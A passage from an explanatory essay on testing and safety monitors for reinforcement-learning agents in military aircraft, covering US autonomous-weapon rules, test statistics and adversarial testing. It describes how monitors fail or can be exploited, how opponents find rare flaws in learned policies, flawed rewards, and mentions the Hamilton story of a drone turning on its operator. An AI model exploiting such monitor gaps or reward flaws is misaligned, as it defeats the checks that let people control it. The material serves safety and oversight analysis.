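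Their theorem shows that a perfect filter does not worsen an ideal agent's performance against opponents who also keep to safe manoeuvres. Against a reckless opponent, the filter should still keep the agent from crashing, but the agent may lose. This gap matters more in war than in sport, because an enemy drone may be designed to ram its target.

### What the monitor takes for granted

A monitor's prediction is only as accurate as its model. In the altitude example, suppose damage or an extra fuel tank cuts the backup's pull-up from 64 to 48 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts the manoeuvre with zero margin now needs 1,667 feet instead of 1,250, and ends up 417 feet below the floor. Blending helps because the pull-up normally begins earlier, but the proof no longer holds. Engineers can raise the floor in the software to allow for such errors if they know roughly how large they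 can be.

Measurement errors cause the same kind of damage. If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, the software enforces a floor 300 feet too low. The height needed is proportional to the square of the rate of descent, so an aircraft descending 10% faster than its instruments indicate needs 21% more height. An enemy who feeds the aircraft false satellite-navigation signals could shift a geofence without altering the software that enforces it.

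Sometimes no safe command exists. If a missile warning comes when an aircraft is low and close to a fence, every way of escaping may break some limit, and a filter that looks for the closest safe command will find none. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a filter to aim for the least harmful action. In simulation, a humanoid robot that received a hard push learned to fall away from an area it had to protect. The filter needs no model of the robot's physics. In a simulated driving task, agents trained with the filter in place earned an average return of 19, compared with 9 for agents that had it added after training. But the filter is a neural network with no formal guarantee, and someone still has to supply the function that measures harm.

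A monitor can help an enemy who knows its limits. If a drone always turns back at a certain line, an opponent can wait just beyond it. If the backup manoeuvre is always a level turn, an opponent who chases the drone towards the line can predict that turn. Training the agent with the monitor in place may reduce this problem, since the agent can learn to avoid positions where the backup would take over.

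### Could a formula decide whether a target is lawful?

All these methods work only if someone can write the limit as a function of things the machine can measure or estimate. That is easy for an altitude limit but seems impossible, with present methods, for a requirement that targets be lawful. The claim about lawfulness should be tested.

The law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. It also forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A safety function for the second rule might look like this:

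h = k × (military advantage) − (expected civilian harm)

No instrument measures military advantage, and it can change within a day. Destroying a bridge, for example, is worth much less once an enemy column has crossed it. People have not agreed on a value for k, the amount of civilian harm that a unit of advantage can justify, and many would object to setting one at all. The first rule is also hard to apply, because soldiers stop being lawful targets the moment they surrender, and the only sign may be a raised hand that the camera doesn't capture.

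However, a monitor doesn't need the whole law. The safe set in Guardrails contains only the states from which one particular turn works, and leaves out others that a good pilot could handle. Similarly, a commander could define a small set of clearly lawful strikes, such as attacks during the next two hours on ships using a naval fire-control radar in a stretch of open sea that patrols have found empty of civilian traffic. The monitor would block every other strike. Its backup would also be simpler than a turn, because before launch the weapon can hold fire.

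This reply is largely right, and such limits are worth having. But the formula only checks position, time and radar signals. The commander judged before the flight that any strike meeting those conditions would be lawful. If a fishing boat then drifts into the area, or the crew of a crippled warship surrenders with its radar still running, h stays positive and the software still allows the strike.

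An image recogniser could supply some of the missing information. Suppose the weapon may fire only if a network puts the probability that the target is military at 99% or more. Even if those probabilities are accurate, up to one strike in a hundred will hit something else, so this rule also limits only an average. Human crews misidentify targets too, and if a recogniser did so less often, that would be a good reason to use one. But its accuracy is measured on images that the enemy did not choose. Engineers also have no safety margin to add for a network that misclassifies a bus as a tank, whereas they can allow for a 300-foot altimeter error by raising the minimum altitude 300 feet.

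## US rules for autonomous weapons and what testing can show

Under US policy, commanders and operators, not software, judge whether an attack is lawful, and the armed forces need evidence that the weapon will do what they intend. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They cover hand-written software as well as learned agents.

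### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the Directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The classification depends on who selects the target, so using RL doesn't change it. An RL agent could fly the aircraft, chase the enemy and time the shot, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous if a person had selected the target.

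An operator may also pick a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. If the operator picks four approaching fighters and the agent decides which to attack first, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any fighter of a certain type inside an area, it is autonomous, because a type of aircraft isn't a specific group. A weapon running the same trained policy can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its orders.

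Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as a supervised gun that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so an agent can fly in trials for years before it needs the second approval.

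Both kinds of weapon must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every shot, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries, keeps its attacks within the intended time and area, and is robust enough to minimise failures. "Minimise" here means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

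The Directive does not set that level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. It requires both developmental and operational tests of AI but does not specify a number of trials or a pass mark. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore partly right in reporting that the Directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI.

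Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior review is in practice. According to a 2019 report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it. Breaking Defense noted that either no programme had triggered the review or any that did had received a waiver. Officials still declined to discuss individual weapons after the 2023 update, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department took the review for a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems, so it may have had an effect even if no weapon went through it.

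### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive and told it to review the text every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a learned policy.

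The office that would judge the tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk. It checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the programmes that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 46, about half the earlier number. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

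Congress has been moving towards more oversight. According to Lawfare, the defence act for fiscal 2026 gave it more information about the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, including the legal analysis. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next act that would write the Directive's review process into law. The draft would make the shrinking test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and require records of the "data and logic" behind each choice of target. Engineers could easily record a neural network's inputs and outputs, but it is unclear what would count as a record of its logic.

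The Pentagon is also building an organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to field such weapons faster. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes it as an answer to an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command's planners had set near-term deadlines for the work.

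International rules are further off. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a binding rule.

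### Applying the rules to a learned policy

Engineers can check some of the Directive's requirements by reading code and documents. For others, they have to watch the weapon operate.

| Requirement | What inspection can establish | What needs trials |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can switch functions off | The switch really disconnects the agent | Whether people notice a fault in time |
| Attacks stay within a set time and area | The limits in the software are correct | Navigation errors and the aircraft's response |
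| The weapon resists tampering | Encryption and access controls | Break-in attempts by skilled testers |
| Staff can audit and explain the technology | The reward, training records and software versions | Whether operators can predict what the agent will do |
| The weapon works against adaptive adversaries | Very little | Fights against opponents who study the agent |

Inspection is useful for RL even though the trained weights are unreadable, because the reward is ordinary code. A reviewer could have found by hand that the published AGAMOTTO rewards reward a squad for pacing back and forth. But training with a sound reward can still produce a flawed policy, as it did with the Go program KataGo, which lost to the cyclic attack.

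The rules are hard to apply to retraining. After initial operational testing, further changes need enough new testing to show that critical safety features have not got worse. New "operating states" need extra tests, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. The language about states suits a hand-written program that switches between modes such as "search", "attack" and "return". If an engineer adds a "pursue" mode, it is clearly something new to test. A learned policy may have only one mode, "agent on", so retraining could change every weight without adding a mode.

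A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. If developers retrain an agent with the same network and training program, they could argue that the algorithm hasn't changed. A tester could reply that the policy is the algorithm that flies the aircraft, and that it is new. The Directive doesn't settle this. I think most engineers would agree that the tester has the better argument when the new policy gives noticeably different commands in the same situations.

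One practical rule would be to run both policies through a fixed set of recorded situations and order a full retest if their commands differ by more than an agreed amount. This would catch large changes but miss a new weakness in a situation outside the set.

The Directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram an AI weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour. RL suits this requirement, since Swift's developers needed less than an hour to train a racing policy. But a retrained policy has no test record of its own, so teams that can retrain faster usually know less about the version now in the aircraft.

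### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

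| Trials without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Falco's 5–0 win over Banger therefore shows only that its chance of winning each fight was above about 55%, assuming the fights were independent. Even success at all 14 test points in the Guardrails flights would be compatible with a failure rate of 19%. The real failure rates may be far lower, but so few trials can't establish that.

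To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. The X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026, and at that rate 30,000 intercepts would take nearly 9,000 flights. A simulator could run that many in a day, but they would establish the failure rate only in simulation. MonoRace's developers found that their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly.

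The formula also applies only if every trial tests the same weapon. Engineers kept changing the software during the X-62A's 21 flights up to September 2023. If they had changed the agent after every seventh flight, the last version would have had only seven clean flights, and the bound would be 35% instead of 13%. Earlier flights still provide some evidence when a change is small, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much for a retrained neural network.

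Trials may also be less independent than they look. If 100 flights are run in ten batches, and all the flights in a batch share the same weather and starting positions, they may carry little more information than ten flights. The bound is 3% for 100 independent flights and 26% for ten. The problem can be worse in a simulator. If neither the policy nor the simulator involves chance, a thousand runs from one starting position will all give the same result and count as only one trial.

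### Why an enemy breaks the calculation

Even 30,000 properly run trials measure an agent's performance only in the conditions in which the testers flew. Suppose an agent always fails when two aircraft cross in front of it at a certain angle, which happens in one ordinary fight out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 fights has a 74% chance of missing the flaw. If an enemy discovers it and can set up the crossing in half of the fights, the failure rate rises to 50%, even though the testers' estimate was right for ordinary fights.

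More trials of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers beat KataGo by training an opponent specifically against it, and the Directive's reference to "adaptive adversaries" seems to call for similar tests. However, it limits these adversaries to "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a programme could satisfy the wording by having pilots try a few clever tactics. In a stronger test, an attacking team would get a copy of the policy, a simulator and a fixed amount of computing, and the testers would report whether the team found a winning trick that also worked in flight.

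If the team fails, a successful trick may still exist, but the result shows how much effort one capable attacker spent without finding it, which a win rate doesn't show. Testers would have to repeat the exercise after retraining, since retraining may fix one weakness and introduce another.

### Searching for rare failures

Developers can make better use of a simulator by searching for trouble instead of waiting for it. Suppose an agent crashes only when a strong gust and a sensor dropout coincide. Each has a probability of 1 in 100 and they are independent, so they coincide once in 10,000 flights. Testers can raise both probabilities to one-half in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. In 1,000 runs, about 250 will have both problems. If the agent crashes in 50 of them, its crash rate under those conditions is 20%, and the real rate is

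0.2 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 50,000

Ordinary simulation would have needed 50,000 flights to see one such crash on average. This method is called importance sampling.

Often nobody knows which combination of conditions to look for. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the simulated gusts, sensor errors and other aircraft, and it scores points for causing a failure with the likeliest disturbances it can find. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used it in 2015 on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and found plausible encounters in which the system let two simulated aircraft come dangerously close. Engineers can study and fix such cases. But the search can't find failures the simulator can't produce, and the corrected failure rate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Engineers know those probabilities fairly well for gusts, but nobody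 has them for an enemy's tactics.

### Proving things about small networks

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tried. It works best on networks made of simple neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network of two such neurons that calculates a climb command c:

c = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

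The input x is how far the aircraft is below its intended height, in hundreds of feet. For every x between 1 and 2, both neurons are active, so the command is c = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which lies between 2 and 3. A flight test could have checked only some of those heights.

The number of on-off combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a solver that avoids checking most of them. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 neurons. They proved several properties, such as that a network would give the right kind of advice in a defined set of encounters, and found an input that violated another. Those networks had learned to reproduce a table of recommended manoeuvres and did not use RL, but the training method doesn't matter because the solver examines only the finished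 network.

Swift's racing policy was similar in size, with 256 neurons in its two hidden layers, but each of Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight networks had 12,288 in its hidden layer. Size is one obstacle. Another is that the proof covers one decision at a time, while a dogfight contains thousands, each of which changes the input to the next. Someone also has to write the property as a formula, which is possible for "never command a dive below 1,000 feet" but not for "never fall for a trick."

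### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Hazard analysis works backwards from harm. Analysts list the commands that a system can give, then ask whether each would be dangerous if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long, or didn't come at all. An Army-funded qualification process from 2025 adapts hazard analysis to RL. For a learned agent, analysts have to ask these questions about training as well as the finished weapon.

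For example, a command to fire is dangerous if a friendly aircraft is in the way. Analysts would ask whether the agent can detect friendly aircraft, whether the training simulator contained any, and whether the reward penalised hitting them. If the simulator contained none, the analysts would know before any flight that the agent has had no chance to learn to hold fire around them. Hamilton's story about the drone is useful, even though no simulation took place, because it is the sort of scenario such an analysis might produce. The method generates good tests and design changes, but it gives no failure rate and depends on the analysts' imagination.

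A safety case combines the different kinds of evidence into one argument. It starts with a claim, such as "the aircraft will not leave the test range", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. This can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 300 clean flights show that an agent gives a dangerous command in at most one flight out of 100, and 3,000 clean challenges show that a monitor misses at most one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens at most once in 100,000 flights. Showing the same by testing the whole aircraft would take 300,000 flights.

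The weak point is the assumption of independence. If a faulty altimeter causes 1 in 100 of the dangerous commands and also keeps the monitor from detecting them, the accident rate rises to about 1 in 9,000. The 3,000 challenges would not have revealed this if the altimeter was working in all of them.

A safety case can also be completed without identifying a serious danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. Reviewers of a learned agent could similarly assume that it is safe because it has flown for years in simulation.

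### What a live missile shot can show

In 2026 an uncrewed US combat aircraft fired a live missile, a step beyond the simulated weapons of the X-62A flights. The launch by itself is poor evidence of autonomy, because the missile would leave the rail in the same way whether a person or software had selected the target. Under the Directive, the aircraft was acting as an autonomous weapon if software chose the target, and as a semi-autonomous one if a person chose it and authorised the shot, even if software flew the approach and picked the moment to fire.

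Observers cannot tell from a missile launch whether reinforcement learning played any part, because conventional software can hold a course, follow a radar track and release a missile when the range is right.

One hit in one attempt is also weak statistical evidence, because it shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%. A first firing is still useful, mainly for testing whether the missile separates cleanly, the data link works and the safety procedures hold. Firing at a target drone on a closed range doesn't test how the weapon would distinguish an enemy from an airliner, or how it would cope with someone trying to deceive it.

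### Faster fielding or stricter proof

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Bondar and Mande published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for moving quickly and states that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Most current drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and a drone that can continue without one is much more useful. Delay also leaves crews at risk. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande argue that Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

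They are inconsistent about Russia's lead, writing first that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and later that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. But their argument doesn't depend on Russia being that far ahead. If a new weapon makes fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, delaying it also harms people. Suppose crews attack the wrong target once in 200 strikes. About 600 trials without an error would show that an agent is no worse, but requiring proof of an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would leave the crews' error rate in place for years.

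Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) argued for stricter proof in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that a rushed update could lead to weapons that kill American troops, allies or local civilians. The United States could lose its bases in the country where this happened, so an adversary would have a reason to provoke such an incident by manipulating a badly tested weapon. This is a serious point, because the adversary would have a motive to look for the rare failures that ordinary trials miss. Autonomous aircraft also look worse in comparison with crews when they all run the same policy and so have the same flaws.

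The two sides disagree more about what may happen before testing is finished than about testing itself. Bondar and Mande want experiments in American training exercises, and the Directive already allows these without approval for fielding. More flights in those exercises would provide the data Gallego wants, if someone independent counts the failures. The harder disagreement is over the definition of a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the present definitions, while Bondar and Mande would extend them to any software that selects targets and directs force, even if it runs on a server and has no weapon of its own. Their change would bring some learned command agents under the senior review, but it would also add work for reviewers and testers while the test office is losing people.

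The amount of testing required should depend on the harm a failure could cause. If an unarmed drone crashes on a test range, its owner loses some parts, so a few dozen trials may be enough. An agent that chooses targets near civilians needs far more testing. The waiver for urgent need is most tempting in a war, when the enemy has the strongest reason to search for the agent's flaws.
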